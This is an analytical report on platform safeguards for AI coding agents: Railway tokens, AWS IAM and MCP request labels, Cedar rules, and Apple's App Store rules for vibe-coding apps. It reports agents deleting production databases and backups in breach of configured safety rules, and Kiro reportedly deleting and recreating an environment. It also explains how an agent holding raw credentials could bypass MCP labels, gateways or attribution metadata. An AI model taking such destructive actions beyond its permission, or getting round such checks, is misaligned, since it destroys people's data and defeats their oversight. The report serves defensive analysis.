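Crane says PocketOS's project configuration contained explicit safety rules, and the agent quoted one that forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Cursor also advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. Crane concluded that such safety instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and the limits have to be in the token system and the API.

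The evidence supports him on this. In the compliance experiment with open-source projects, agents often ignored a rule even when the researchers copied it into the agents' instructions. Choosing a better model may not be enough either. Crane was paying for what was then Anthropic's flagship model. According to a Russian report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), that model's successor, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake in July. It confused a production environment with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

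Railway's 48-hour rule applies whether or not the caller is an agent, and regardless of which company made the agent or what it has read. It would have protected antjanlaban as well as Crane. A developer who switches from Cursor to another agent does not have to set the rule up again. Instructions are still useful for things a platform cannot determine, such as whether a particular volume is safe to delete. In its August guide, Railway tells agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job and to ask the user before installing its tools, but an agent that ignores this advice can still use an account token.

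### Railway's own agent and connection service

Railway also used its response to promote its products. Abdelwahab wrote that instead of calling the API with a token from a file, agents should use "the ones we've designed for them", meaning Railway's command-line tool, the Railway Agent, and a hosted service that connects outside agents through MCP. Tom's Hardware listed the encouragement to use Railway's agent among the company's changes. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) notes that Railway was already promoting coding agents to customers before the accident.

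The connection service has security advantages. The developer signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the service issues short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab overstated the protection by claiming that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because it gets a fixed list of tools. The PocketOS agent could run commands on a computer that held an account token, so it could have bypassed the connection service and called the API directly. The service also includes a tool that applies pending changes, some of them destructive, and Railway leaves it to the outside agent's software to ask for confirmation.

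Railway's August guide recommends the command-line tool for agents running on the developer's own machine, where the tool saves a login session. In September, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced that agents could also use this login to reach the connection service. Reusing the login saves the developer a step, but it means a credential is stored on disk again, and Abdelwahab had presented the service as a way to avoid that.

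Railway still supports its competitors' agents, with a one-command setup for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Copilot and others. Its sandboxes, which became available on every plan in September, come with several of these agents installed, according to Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026). But the connection service directs outside agents to hand complicated jobs to Railway Agent, so a customer who starts with Claude may end up using Railway's agent for much of the work.

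There is little evidence that Railway's agent is safer. Abdelwahab says it stages all destructive operations for the user to review, and that Railway continuously tests its behaviour. But in spring 2026, johanstivenrengifo reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. In July, denseflux (2026) reported in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that the agent had mistakenly connected a new program to the production database, and the program overwrote the data. These are two users' accounts, with no figures on how often such accidents happen with any agent.

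Railway refused to restore denseflux's data. Its support bot wrote that the company does not recover data after user-initiated actions, including "actions taken by the Agent on your behalf". This policy makes customers responsible for the mistakes of an agent that Railway itself sells. The customer was on the cheaper Hobby plan and had no backups. The bot first said that the plan included them, then apologised when denseflux produced a screenshot showing that only Pro customers could use them.

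Crane got a better result, although his own agent had deleted the data with his token. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events such as data centre failures, and Cooper mentioned them when he explained the rescue. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, shkumbin asked whether Railway could search such backups for a deleted project. The bot answered that they were only for failures of the platform itself and that there was "no one-time exception path". Shkumbin's project had been gone for more than two months, so there may have been nothing left to find. But antjanlaban had made the same API call less than two weeks before Crane, and the employee who replied called the deletion permanent and did not offer to look for a copy. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April. Railway has not published a rule that explains the difference.

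### Tokens after the October attack

Soon afterwards, on 20 October, an attacker broke out of the part of Railway's system that builds customers' software and stole a credential used by Railway's own build servers. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, explain that the credential was supposed to authorise only build work, but another internal system accepted it as trusted. The attacker used it to read data from other customers' builds, then obtained a copy of Railway's code and found further ways in. The attacker eventually decrypted stored settings, which can include passwords and keys, from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

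On the evening of 21 October, Railway invalidated every user session and token on the platform, including any forgotten account tokens left in customers' files. Customers whose scripts and agents relied on tokens had to create new ones. In early December, Railway still offered the same account, workspace and project tokens, and no token that could change a domain but not delete a database. In August, it had introduced access groups for Enterprise customers, which let administrators decide which people can reach which projects (Railway, *Changelog #0303*, 2026), but Railway warns that turning them on does not change what a workspace token can reach.

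## Amazon Web Services' identity and policy rules for agents

AWS, the largest cloud provider, lets customers allow or deny each type of action separately, which Railway's tokens do not support. Its permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), long predates coding agents and applies to both people and agents. But customers have to write the rules themselves, and even Amazon's engineers have made mistakes in them.

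### How AWS decides on a request

Suppose the recipe company hosts its site on AWS. Each request to AWS comes from an identity, usually a user or a role. A user is typically one person with a lasting password or key. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily, using credentials that expire within hours. If the PocketOS agent had found a role's credentials in an old file, they would probably have expired.

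The company's administrators write policies, which list the actions an identity may or may not take, on which resources and under what conditions. AWS refuses every request unless a policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit denial in another policy overrides that permission. Only the root user, the login that opened the account, has full access without any policy, so no agent should hold that login.

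AWS refuses any action that no policy mentions, but only until somebody adds a policy that allows it. An explicit denial holds whatever other policies allow, as AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* explains. Administrators can attach policies to a resource as well as to an identity, and within one account, permission from either is enough, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. For example, an administrator might leave deletion out of an agent's role without knowing that the company's photo store has its own policy permitting it. An explicit denial is therefore safer for anything the agent must never do.

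### Labels for requests from agents

A coding agent on a developer's laptop often uses the developer's AWS credentials, so its requests look like the developer's own. In December 2025, AWS previewed four MCP servers that it runs to connect agents to its services. The most general, the AWS MCP Server, lets an agent call more than 15,000 AWS operations. It became generally available in May 2026, and InfoQ (2026) shows how to connect Claude Code to it with the credentials already on a developer's computer.

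AWS says customers wanted agents to work within their existing permissions, but also wanted the option of stricter rules for agents than for people. It therefore adds two labels to each request that passes through an AWS-managed MCP server. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` records that the request came through such a server, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` records which one. The server then forwards the request to the service that would carry it out, such as file storage, where AWS checks it against the customer's policies. An administrator can write a policy that applies only to requests with a certain label.

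At the recipe company, the administrator wants the agent to deploy code to a test copy of the site but never to delete production photos. The developer occasionally has to delete photos herself, so her role needs that permission. The administrator writes three rules:

| Effect | Action | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deploy new code | Test site | None |
| Allow | View, add and delete files | Production photo store | None |
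| Deny | Delete files or the store itself | Production photo store | The request came through an AWS-managed MCP server |

First, the agent asks to deploy the like button to the test site. The MCP server verifies who signed the request, adds the labels and forwards it to AWS. AWS checks for denials, but the only one concerns production photos. The first rule allows the deployment, so it goes ahead.

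Later the agent decides that some production photos are duplicates and asks to delete them. The second rule allows this, because the agent is using the developer's role. But the third rule denies it, because the request matches that rule's action, photo store and label. A denial overrides a permission, so AWS refuses. If the developer sends the same request from AWS's website, it has no MCP label, so AWS deletes the photos. If the agent tries to delete the test site, AWS also refuses, because no rule allows it.

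The third rule follows one of AWS's sample policies. It covers deletion but not overwriting, so an agent that can add files could replace a photo with an empty file of the same name. The original would be lost unless the store keeps old versions.

The other gap is more serious. The labels show which route a request took but not who made it. An agent that can run commands on the developer's laptop can use AWS's ordinary command-line tool with the same credentials. Its request then arrives without a label, and AWS deletes the photos. To close this gap, the administrator could give the agent its own role with no permission to delete production data, and keep the developer's credentials where the agent can't read them.

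A missing label can also block people unintentionally. Another AWS sample policy denies access to its container service unless the request carries the label of a particular MCP server. A developer's direct request has no such label, so the rule blocks it too. That is fine if the company wants everyone to use that server, but not if it only meant to stop agents from using a different one.

### The Kiro interruption

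In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an interruption at AWS the previous December. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people who said that engineers had let Kiro change a system and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Reuters reported that the region was one of AWS's two in mainland China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

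Amazon and the newspaper agree that an interruption happened and that someone had too much access. Amazon has not denied that Kiro made the changes. The 13-hour duration and the claim that Kiro decided to delete the environment come from the newspaper's unnamed sources. Amazon called the event brief but did not say how long it lasted.

The two sides also disagree about where a second incident happened. The *Financial Times* reported that it involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

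Amazon says it added numerous safeguards after the December event but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder reports that before the incidents the AI tools had the same permissions as human operators, with no such review.

Amazon's distinction between user error and AI error helps it sell Kiro but does less to prevent accidents. As Amazon argues, an engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but an engineer would probably have been less likely to consider deletion a reasonable repair. The role allowed the deletion, and Kiro apparently chose it. Peer review addresses access, which Amazon can control more reliably than Kiro's choices.

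Customers can expect similar mistakes, since few know IAM as well as AWS does. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live environment, including years of course data, while using Claude Code. Because of a setup error on his new laptop, the automation misidentified which resources were real. AWS support helped him restore the data.

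Nolan also reports that Amazon held a meeting in March about a series of outages on its shopping website and app. An internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and AI was not the cause. It said its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. As in December, Amazon's explanation suggests that access limits should have been tighter.

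### Separate identities for agents

Broad access does more harm when several programs share it. If the developer, her agent and an automated deployment job all use one role, a policy that checks the sender's identity cannot easily distinguish them, because AWS identifies the sender by the name of the role rather than the user who assumed it.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates a way to distinguish a developer from an agent running on her laptop. Agents usually leave identifying information in the settings of the programs they launch. Claude Code, for example, supplies a session number. Steele's tool looks for this information when a program asks for AWS credentials and sends the result to a login service. A feature of Apple's macOS 27 lets that service verify that the message came from an unaltered copy of the tool, so an agent can't simply send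 a false message. AWS then records the result in its audit log.

Steele's sample record identifies him, the agent he was using (Amp) and its session, and includes his laptop's serial number. If a file store were deleted, an administrator could trace the deletion to the conversation that led to it. The company could also write a policy that allows an action when a person requests it but denies it when her agent does, even if the agent doesn't use AWS's MCP servers.

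But an agent that removed the identifying information before requesting credentials would look like a person. Steele says the method is meant for improving operations, not for stopping a malicious agent. He also says that AI wrote the demonstration code and that he has not reviewed it closely.

On 1 December AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives each agent its own identity and credentials. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* ("AWS strengthens cloud security by giving AI agents their own identity credentials"; 林, 2026), published four days later, describes a free preview. AWS compares a running program's environment with a template and then issues a short-lived credential. One type of credential lasts at most an hour, and the other lasts 12 hours by default, which administrators can reduce to one hour. The preview works only with AWS's container service and its managed service for running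 agents.

A separate identity makes an agent easier to trace but does not by itself restrict it. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that an agent with a broad role can still do everything the role permits. It quotes AWS's promise that an agent will have "no more access than the person it's working for". At the recipe company, that limit would still let the agent delete production photos, because the developer can.

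Microsoft and Google have taken similar approaches. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, registers agents in the same directory that companies use for employees. Administrators can name a person responsible for each agent and block agents that appear risky. Google Cloud gives each agent on its managed service its own identity, and administrators grant it permissions as they would a person. Like AWS's preview, Google's system uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs. Microsoft's design suits companies that want to manage agents alongside staff, while AWS and Google tie an agent's identity more closely to the running program.

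### Checking tool calls with Cedar

IAM controls access to AWS's own services, but an agent may also use outside tools, for instance to refund a customer. Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, can check those calls too. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service's Gateway intercepts each of the agent's requests and compares it with the AWS customer's rules before allowing access to the tool. The feature became generally available on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

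The check runs outside the agent's code, so a malicious instruction that misleads the agent does not change the rules. Once a customer attaches rules to a Gateway, the Gateway blocks every tool call the rules do not permit. AWS notes that this covers only calls that go through the Gateway. An agent with a tool's password and an open internet connection could contact the tool directly, just as an agent with a developer's credentials can bypass the MCP servers.

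Customers write the rules in Cedar, a permissions language that AWS developed and released as open source. A rule can depend on the user, the tool and the information the agent sends to the tool. For example, the recipe company could allow its deployment tool to run only when the agent enters "test" as the destination.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of $500 or less. Its sample rule, however, permits only amounts below $500, so the Gateway would refuse if John's agent tried to refund exactly $500. This error is harmless, but the Gateway enforces rules as written, so it would also enforce a harmful error.

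Customers can also describe a rule in ordinary language and have AWS translate it into Cedar. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* tried this in December 2025, asking AWS to allow viewing order information but prohibit updates and new orders. AWS produced one rule permitting viewing and another forbidding the other two actions. Classmethod found this convenient for first drafts but was unsure how much the translation could handle.

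A year later, AWS previewed AWS Greenlight, which takes this further. It translates a company's written rules into a form it can check, then uses automated reasoning, a way of proving statements mathematically, to verify that agents will follow them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that companies would no longer have to test an agent in thousands of situations. But KBY Technologies notes that the proof covers how AWS enforces the rules, not whether the rules are right. For example, a proof that John's agent never refunds $500 could be valid even if the company wanted a different rule.

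### What a customer would have to rewrite

The more carefully a company restricts its agents on AWS, the more work it has to redo if it leaves. The recipe company, for example, would have to redo its restrictions if it moved to Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure.

| What the company has on AWS | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| IAM policies | Rewrite them with the new provider's names for actions and resources |
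| Roles and temporary credentials | Create new identities and update every program that uses the old ones |
| Denials based on MCP labels | Find another way to recognise agents' requests |
| Denials that cover the whole organisation | Rebuild them for the new provider's account structure |
| Cedar rules in AgentCore | Keep the logic, replace the AWS names, and find another gateway to enforce them |
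| Searches and alerts on AWS's audit log | Rewrite them for a different log format |

Translating each line is not enough, because the providers combine permissions differently. Google, for example, keeps denials in separate policies. The company would also have to test that the new system refuses everything the old one refused. Somebody will notice a missing permission because a program stops working, but nobody may notice a missing denial until an agent deletes the photos.

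Cedar makes part of this easier. Anyone can run its open-source software on another cloud or their own servers, and the logic of the refund rule (John, this tool, this amount) would still work there. But the rule also refers to an AgentCore user type and to a gateway by its AWS address. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, rules must also fit a schema, a list of permitted names and types that AWS generates from the tools connected to the customer's Gateway. The company would have to replace the Gateway and the translation from ordinary language, since both are AWS services.

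SPIFFE is useful in the same limited way. Another provider may recognise the format of an agent's identity, but the company still has to decide what that identity can do there.

These costs give AWS a commercial reason to offer detailed controls, and they are relevant to its position as a gatekeeper under EU law. The controls also protect customers, and the ones described here apply to other companies' agents as well as to Kiro. Most companies would probably be wrong to avoid them in order to make leaving AWS easier, because their agents would be less safe.

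### Who sets the rules

AWS decides which actions a policy can name, which labels to add to requests, and what happens when no rule applies. The customer writes the policy, so the recipe company's administrator decides what the agent can do with the photos. She can also use a single rule to forbid all use of AWS's MCP servers throughout the company, even if the developer disagrees.

AWS's rules give customers more authority than GitHub's Copilot policies do. An AWS role can do nothing until someone configures it, whereas in October GitHub switched on features that administrators had never configured. AWS administrators also have more chances to make mistakes, because an agent's safety depends on rules they may have written in a hurry.

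Greenlight would give AWS a larger part in writing the policy. KBY Technologies reports that Greenlight starts with basic rules against problems such as data sharing, then reads the customer's procedures and recommends more rules. A busy administrator may accept these without much thought, and AWS would then in effect have written them.

AWS can also change what a customer's existing policy does. Customers could originally block the AWS MCP Server by denying actions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, but AWS retired those actions when it simplified the system. It now warns that denials based on them "no longer have any effect" and tells customers to use the new labels instead. An administrator who missed the notice would still see the old denial in her policy, but it would no longer stop an agent from using the server.

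## Apple's App Store rules and apps that generate software

Unlike AWS, which leaves its customers to write most of the rules for their agents, Apple writes the App Store's rules itself and checks every app against them before iPhone owners can download it. Most coding agents aren't subject to these rules because they run on a developer's computer or a company's servers. The exceptions are apps that let people build software on the phone by describing what they want, a practice called vibe coding. From December 2025, Apple blocked updates to at least three of these apps: Replit, Vibecode and Anything.

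### What guideline 2.5.2 forbids

App Review is Apple's check of an app before listing it. According to Apple's *App Review* page, the check also covers updates. Apple can reject an update but leave the previous version in the store, so an app may remain available for months while its developer cannot improve it.

Guideline 2.5.2 of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* requires each app to be self-contained. An app may not download, install or run code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app" or of other apps. Without such a rule, a dishonest developer could submit a harmless flashlight app and, once it was approved, have it download a program that copies the user's contacts.

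The guideline has an exception for educational apps that teach programming or let students test code. These apps may download code "in limited circumstances" if they use it for no other purpose and let the user see and edit all of it. The blog post *Executable Code in Educational Apps* quotes an earlier, broader exception for "apps designed to teach, develop, or test executable code", which would have suited a professional coding tool better.

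Apple may reject even an educational app. In *Guideline 2.5.2 Rejection for Educational Coding App*, the developer of Kodogram, a platform for learning to program, wrote that Apple had rejected it twice although users could view and edit all the code before running it. This is only the developer's account.

### Why previews are a problem

Suppose the recipe company's developer asks an app-building tool on her iPhone for a small program that turns recipes into shopping lists. The tool sends her request to a model, which writes the code. The tool then opens the program in a web view, a browser panel inside its own app. Apple's reviewers approved that app, but they never saw the program now running inside it. If she asks for a change, she gets another unreviewed program a few minutes later.

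Under Apple's reading of the guideline, each generated program adds functionality to the app after review. The developer of an app builder could reply that the app's function is to display whatever the user asks for, and that this function never changes.

Apple's developer licence gives app builders some support. 9to5Mac's *Apple steps up crackdown on vibe coding apps* explains that clause 3.3.1(B) allows an app to download certain code if it "does not change the primary purpose" of the app by adding features inconsistent with what the developer advertised. Previewing generated software is what an app builder advertises. But guideline 2.5.2 has no such allowance, and developers have to comply with both documents.

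Guideline 4.7 lets apps provide small web-based programs that are not part of the reviewed code. The app's developer must ensure that every program follows Apple's rules and must supply an index with links to all of them. A company that offers 50 small games can do that, but it would be much harder for an app-building service whose users create new programs all day, many of them private.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, denied that the company's app downloads new code after approval. He said he was prepared to prove this in court, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026).

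### Replit, Vibecode and Anything

In March 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Apple was blocking updates to Replit and Vibecode. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* summarises the report. Replit had not updated its app since January, and the app had fallen from first to third among free developer tools in Apple's rankings. A source familiar with the matter said Replit partly blamed the fall on the lack of updates.

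Apple was reportedly close to approving both Replit and Vibecode if they made changes. Replit would have to open generated programs in an outside browser instead of its own web view. The recipe developer could still build her shopping list, but she would have to switch between two apps to test it. Apple's reviewers indicated that Vibecode would probably be approved if it stopped generating software for Apple devices. That is a much larger concession. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026), a blog post that collects reports on the dispute, says it "sounds like removing the core functionality".

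Apple may prefer an outside browser for security reasons, though it has not publicly given this as its reason. An app can give its own web view access to phone features that ordinary web pages cannot reach, and guideline 4.7 forbids developers from extending this access to outside programs without Apple's permission. In Safari, the shopping list would run with the same limits as any other web page.

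The vibe coding app Anything launched on the iPhone in November 2025, and Apple began blocking its updates in December. According to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026), co-founder Dhruv Amin proposed the same compromise, submitting an update that moved previews to a web browser. Apple rejected the update and removed the app on 26 March 2026, citing guideline 2.5.2.

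The vibe coding app Anything returned to the App Store on 3 April, and the company behind it announced that Apple had "caved". By 6 April it had disappeared again, according to AppleInsider's *Vibe coding app's victory lap cut very short by the App Store*, which cited searches in several regions. The developers then published an account, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*, saying that they had tried four technical approaches to address what Apple had told them and that Apple had rejected all four.

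On 15 May, Masad announced that Replit had "worked things out with Apple" and released its first iPhone update in four months. Neither company disclosed the terms of the agreement, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026), so it is unclear whether Replit moved its previews to an outside browser.

| App | What Apple did | Compromise discussed | Last reported status |
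|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Blocked updates for four months | Previews in an outside browser | Updated on 15 May 2026, on undisclosed terms |
| Vibecode | Blocked updates | No more software for Apple devices | Close to approval in March 2026 if it made changes |
| Anything | Blocked updates from December 2025, then removed the app twice | Previews in an outside browser, which Apple rejected | Missing from the store on 6 April 2026 |

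The published rules do not readily explain the different outcomes. Apple may have objected most to building iPhone software on an iPhone, which would explain its request to Vibecode. But Replit promoted its May update partly by inviting people to import projects from rival services and turn them into mobile apps. Differences in how the three apps work may have mattered, but only Apple and the developers know the details.

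### Apple's reasons and its own interests

Apple mainly argues that App Review protects users only if the app on their phones is the one reviewers saw. This is a good argument for some restrictions on app builders, because an app that can run any program could be used to get around every other App Store rule, including those on children's privacy and payments. AppleInsider adds that Apple designed its review for apps that stay the same between updates, but AI coding tools produce new software continuously.

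Apple denies that it is targeting vibe coding. It told MacRumors that it has no rules specifically against vibe coding apps and that its guidelines are meant to encourage innovation while keeping users safe. Replit's return supports the denial, as does Apple's continued acceptance of apps that people build with AI on other devices. Vercel's v0, another AI app builder, reportedly faced no such limits, which also supports the denial but leaves it unclear why Apple enforced the rule against some builders and not others.

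Apple also enforced the rule late. The blog post on the rejected updates questions why Apple approved the apps in the first place if they violated a longstanding rule. Reviewers may have missed the problem, and a mistaken approval doesn't oblige Apple to repeat it. But a startup plans its product around that approval. Amin says people had used Anything to publish thousands of apps in the App Store, and those customers could no longer rely on a working iPhone version.

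Apple and Anything also disagree about notice. Anything's developers say they heard no concerns before December. Apple says it generally explains violations and helps developers fix them, and that it stayed in consistent contact with the developer described in The Information's March report. Both accounts could be accurate if Apple explained each rejection without describing a design that would pass.

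Apple warns in its guidelines that "new apps presenting new questions may result in new rules at any time". On offensive content, it quotes a Supreme Court justice's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". This flexibility helps Apple respond to products that nobody foresaw, but it makes it hard for developers to check whether a design complies before paying engineers to build it.

Apple also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It makes Xcode, the program developers use to build software for Apple devices, and AppleInsider notes that Apple keeps adding AI coding features to it. App builders compete with Xcode by letting people make apps without it, or even without a Mac. According to MacRumors, some developers believe Apple wants to steer them toward its own tools, which would make it harder for them to switch to another platform later.

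A developer who uses AI in Xcode finishes the app before submitting it to App Review, so the reviewers see what customers will get. An app builder on an iPhone runs its previews before any review. However, the person previewing a program is usually the one who asked for it, and she may not intend to share it. A malicious preview could still harm her, but the danger to the public is much smaller than with the flashlight app, whose users never agreed to run new code.

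Apple could also lose revenue. If people can build their own shopping list apps and run them inside an app builder, they have less reason to buy one from the store, where Apple generally requires apps to sell digital features through its own payment system. But Apple also gains when people use the builders to make new apps and submit them to the store, as Anything's customers did. The changes Apple reportedly asked for fit a security motive and a commercial one about equally well.

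### The load on App Review

Even without app builders on phones, AI has given Apple's reviewers far more to check. Apple said at its developer conference in June 2026 that it was receiving more than 1,000 app submissions an hour, according to *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026). At that rate, it would receive almost nine million a year.

The market research firm Sensor Tower gives much lower numbers. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* cites the firm's estimate that submissions have risen steadily over the past few years from a low of around 420,000. Apple's figure and Sensor Tower's probably measure different things. Apple reviews every new app and every update, and developers may resubmit an app after each rejection. If Apple counted every submission, its figure would be a good measure of the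 reviewers' workload but would greatly overstate the number of new apps.

A third measure is the number of new apps that pass review and are released. Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that new releases doubled in the first half of 2026, almost matching the total for all of 2025. Downloads rose by only 2%, so reviewers are spending much of their extra effort on apps that few people will install, and established apps have to wait in the same queue.

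Some developers have reported long delays in app review. On Apple's *App Review* forum in October, one wrote that their first app had waited more than 12 days, although Apple had agreed to speed up the review. A family law firm in Texas was waiting for approval of an app that had to replace its client portal on 29 October. Google had already approved the Android version, so only clients with iPhones risked losing access. These cases don't show how long a typical review takes, because people with normal waiting times have little reason to post.

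Apple raised its standards for submissions in June. Burkhardt considers this an improvement but not a full solution, since the App Store is the only real way to distribute iPhone apps in most of the world. Blocking app builders on phones would reduce submissions only slightly, because people can generate and submit the same apps from a computer.

### Generated apps and hidden features

Under guideline 4.2.6, Apple rejects apps made with an app generation service unless the provider of the app's content submits them directly. If a recipe company used such a service to make a cooking app, the company, not the service, would have to submit it.

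The service may also put all its clients into a single app. Apple's example is a restaurant finder with a page for each restaurant. The recipe company would then share an app with other food businesses and would not need to submit its own for review, but it would have less control over how its recipes appeared.

Guideline 4.2.6 makes someone answerable for each generated app, which is useful when hundreds come from the same tool. The app builder Anything was designed to fit this rule, since its users submitted apps through their own developer accounts. The guideline does little to limit the number of submissions, because 500 clients of one tool can each submit an app. To limit that number, Apple relies more on its spam rules, which let it reject another app in a crowded category unless it offers something unusual.

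On 16 October 2026, Apple added guideline 2.5.19, which bans apps that behave differently during review than afterward. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) describes the guideline as part of a set of changes against harmful content and deceptive review practices. Apple's main example is an app that hides its ability to make fake nude images of real people until it passes review.

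Rijo (2026) points out in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that Apple does not present the change as a new prohibition. Guideline 2.3.1 already banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and required developers to describe each new feature to reviewers. The penalties can be severe. By Rijo's count, Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts last year for all causes.

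Guideline 2.5.19 covers a case that 2.5.2 misses, in which a dishonest developer includes a harmful feature in the code that Apple reviews and switches it on later, without downloading anything. Replit and Anything said openly that their apps generate software, so a rule against concealment gives Apple little reason to exclude them.

Apple's rule against hidden or dormant features could matter more to people who build apps with AI and do not read the code. Suppose an agent adds an unfinished photo-sharing feature to a recipe company's app, hides the button and never mentions it. The company might then submit an app with a dormant feature without knowing it. Apple holds developers responsible for everything in their apps, including parts that other companies supply, so the company would be unwise to rely on ignorance as a defence. It could reduce the risk by having the agent list every feature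 it added and checking that list against the code before submission.

### Appeals and other routes to users

A developer who disagrees with a rejection can reply to the reviewers or appeal to Apple's App Review Board. The board is part of Apple, so the same company writes the rules and hears complaints about them, as Van Loo found on other large platforms. An appeal may correct a reviewer's mistake, but it is less likely to help a developer who objects to the rule itself.

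Developers with a large enough audience can also complain in public. On 2 April, Anything's developers wrote on X that Apple was "scared" of vibe coding, and the app briefly returned the next day. Masad threatened to sue about two weeks before Replit's update appeared. The timing doesn't prove that publicity helped either company, because both were also negotiating in private. The developer of a small educational app like Kodogram is much less likely to make the news.

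Those who cannot get into the App Store have several other ways to reach iPhone users, but guideline 2.5.2 applies to many of them.

| Route | Where it is available | Does guideline 2.5.2 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| TestFlight, Apple's service for trial versions | Wherever Apple offers it | Yes |
| Another company's app marketplace | EU and Japan | Yes |
| Download from the developer's website | EU | Yes |
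| Installation from Xcode on one's own device | Anywhere, with a Mac | Apple does not review the app |
| A website that opens in Safari | Anywhere | No |

In the EU, where the Digital Markets Act limits Apple's control over distribution, developers can offer iPhone apps through other marketplaces or their own websites. Apple still checks these apps, in a process it calls notarisation, and applies guideline 2.5.2 to them. An app builder that Apple rejected for its previews could therefore face the same objection on a rival marketplace. Guideline 4.2.6 does not apply to apps distributed this way, so a generation service could submit them for its clients.

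The web is the easiest way around 2.5.2. A builder can run entirely as a website, and the recipe developer can open both the builder and her shopping list in Safari without Apple reviewing either. Apple recommends the web to developers who don't like the store's rules. But web pages can use fewer of the phone's features, and customers who look in the App Store won't find them.

After Apple removed Anything from the App Store a second time, its developers promised a companion desktop program that would let people preview apps on their phones. They had already launched a service that builds an iPhone app in the cloud from a text message. Apple also suggests Xcode for people who only want to show an app to family and friends, but Xcode requires a Mac, and the app builders were trying to reach customers such as iPhone owners who don't have one.

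## Rival code editors and their access to extensions, models and tools

Companies that make code editors for laptops can reach customers without Apple's approval, but they depend on other companies for much of what their editors do. Cursor and Windsurf, two editors with built-in coding agents, began as forks of Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), which means they are separate products developed from copies of its code. Microsoft publishes most of that code under a licence that lets anyone, including competitors, do this.

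The Eclipse Foundation's *Why Cursor, Windsurf and co fork VS Code* explains that a fork gives a startup an editor programmers already know and lets it change parts that Microsoft closes to add-ons. The foundation promotes Eclipse Theia, a rival base for building editors, so it has a reason to stress the drawbacks of forking. But it is right that forks still depend on Microsoft, most visibly for extensions. Cursor and Windsurf also needed language models from companies that sell competing agents, and they needed connections to the services where their customers keep bug reports and data.

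### Extensions and Microsoft's marketplace

An extension adds a feature to an editor, such as support for a programming language. If the recipe company has some old C++ code that resizes photos, its developer can use Microsoft's C/C++ extension to complete half-typed names, flag errors and pause the running program to look for a bug. Without it or a substitute, her editor does little more than edit text.

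Microsoft distributes extensions through the Visual Studio Marketplace. In the terms of use, Microsoft describes them as products that work with specific Microsoft software, including Visual Studio, VS Code and GitHub Codespaces. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Compliance* pointed out that the terms prevent other companies' editors from connecting to the Marketplace, and asked how Cursor could still offer Microsoft's C# and C/C++ extensions.

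The Marketplace terms govern where an editor gets extensions. Whether people may run an extension in that editor depends on the extension's own licence. Many authors choose open licences, so they can publish the same extension in another store. Microsoft's licences for some of its own extensions rule that out. One such licence, *C# Dev Kit for Visual Studio Code and Its Family of Extensions*, permits use only with VS Code and other named Microsoft products.

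In April 2025, the C/C++ extension stopped working in Cursor and in VSCodium, a free version of VS Code built by volunteers. According to the new error message, which a Cursor user reported in *C/C++ Extension Usage Restriction Message Appears in Cursor*, the extension "may be used only with" a list of Microsoft products. The Eclipse Foundation says this clause had been in the licence since 2020. Microsoft had tolerated violations for years before it began enforcing the clause through the software itself.

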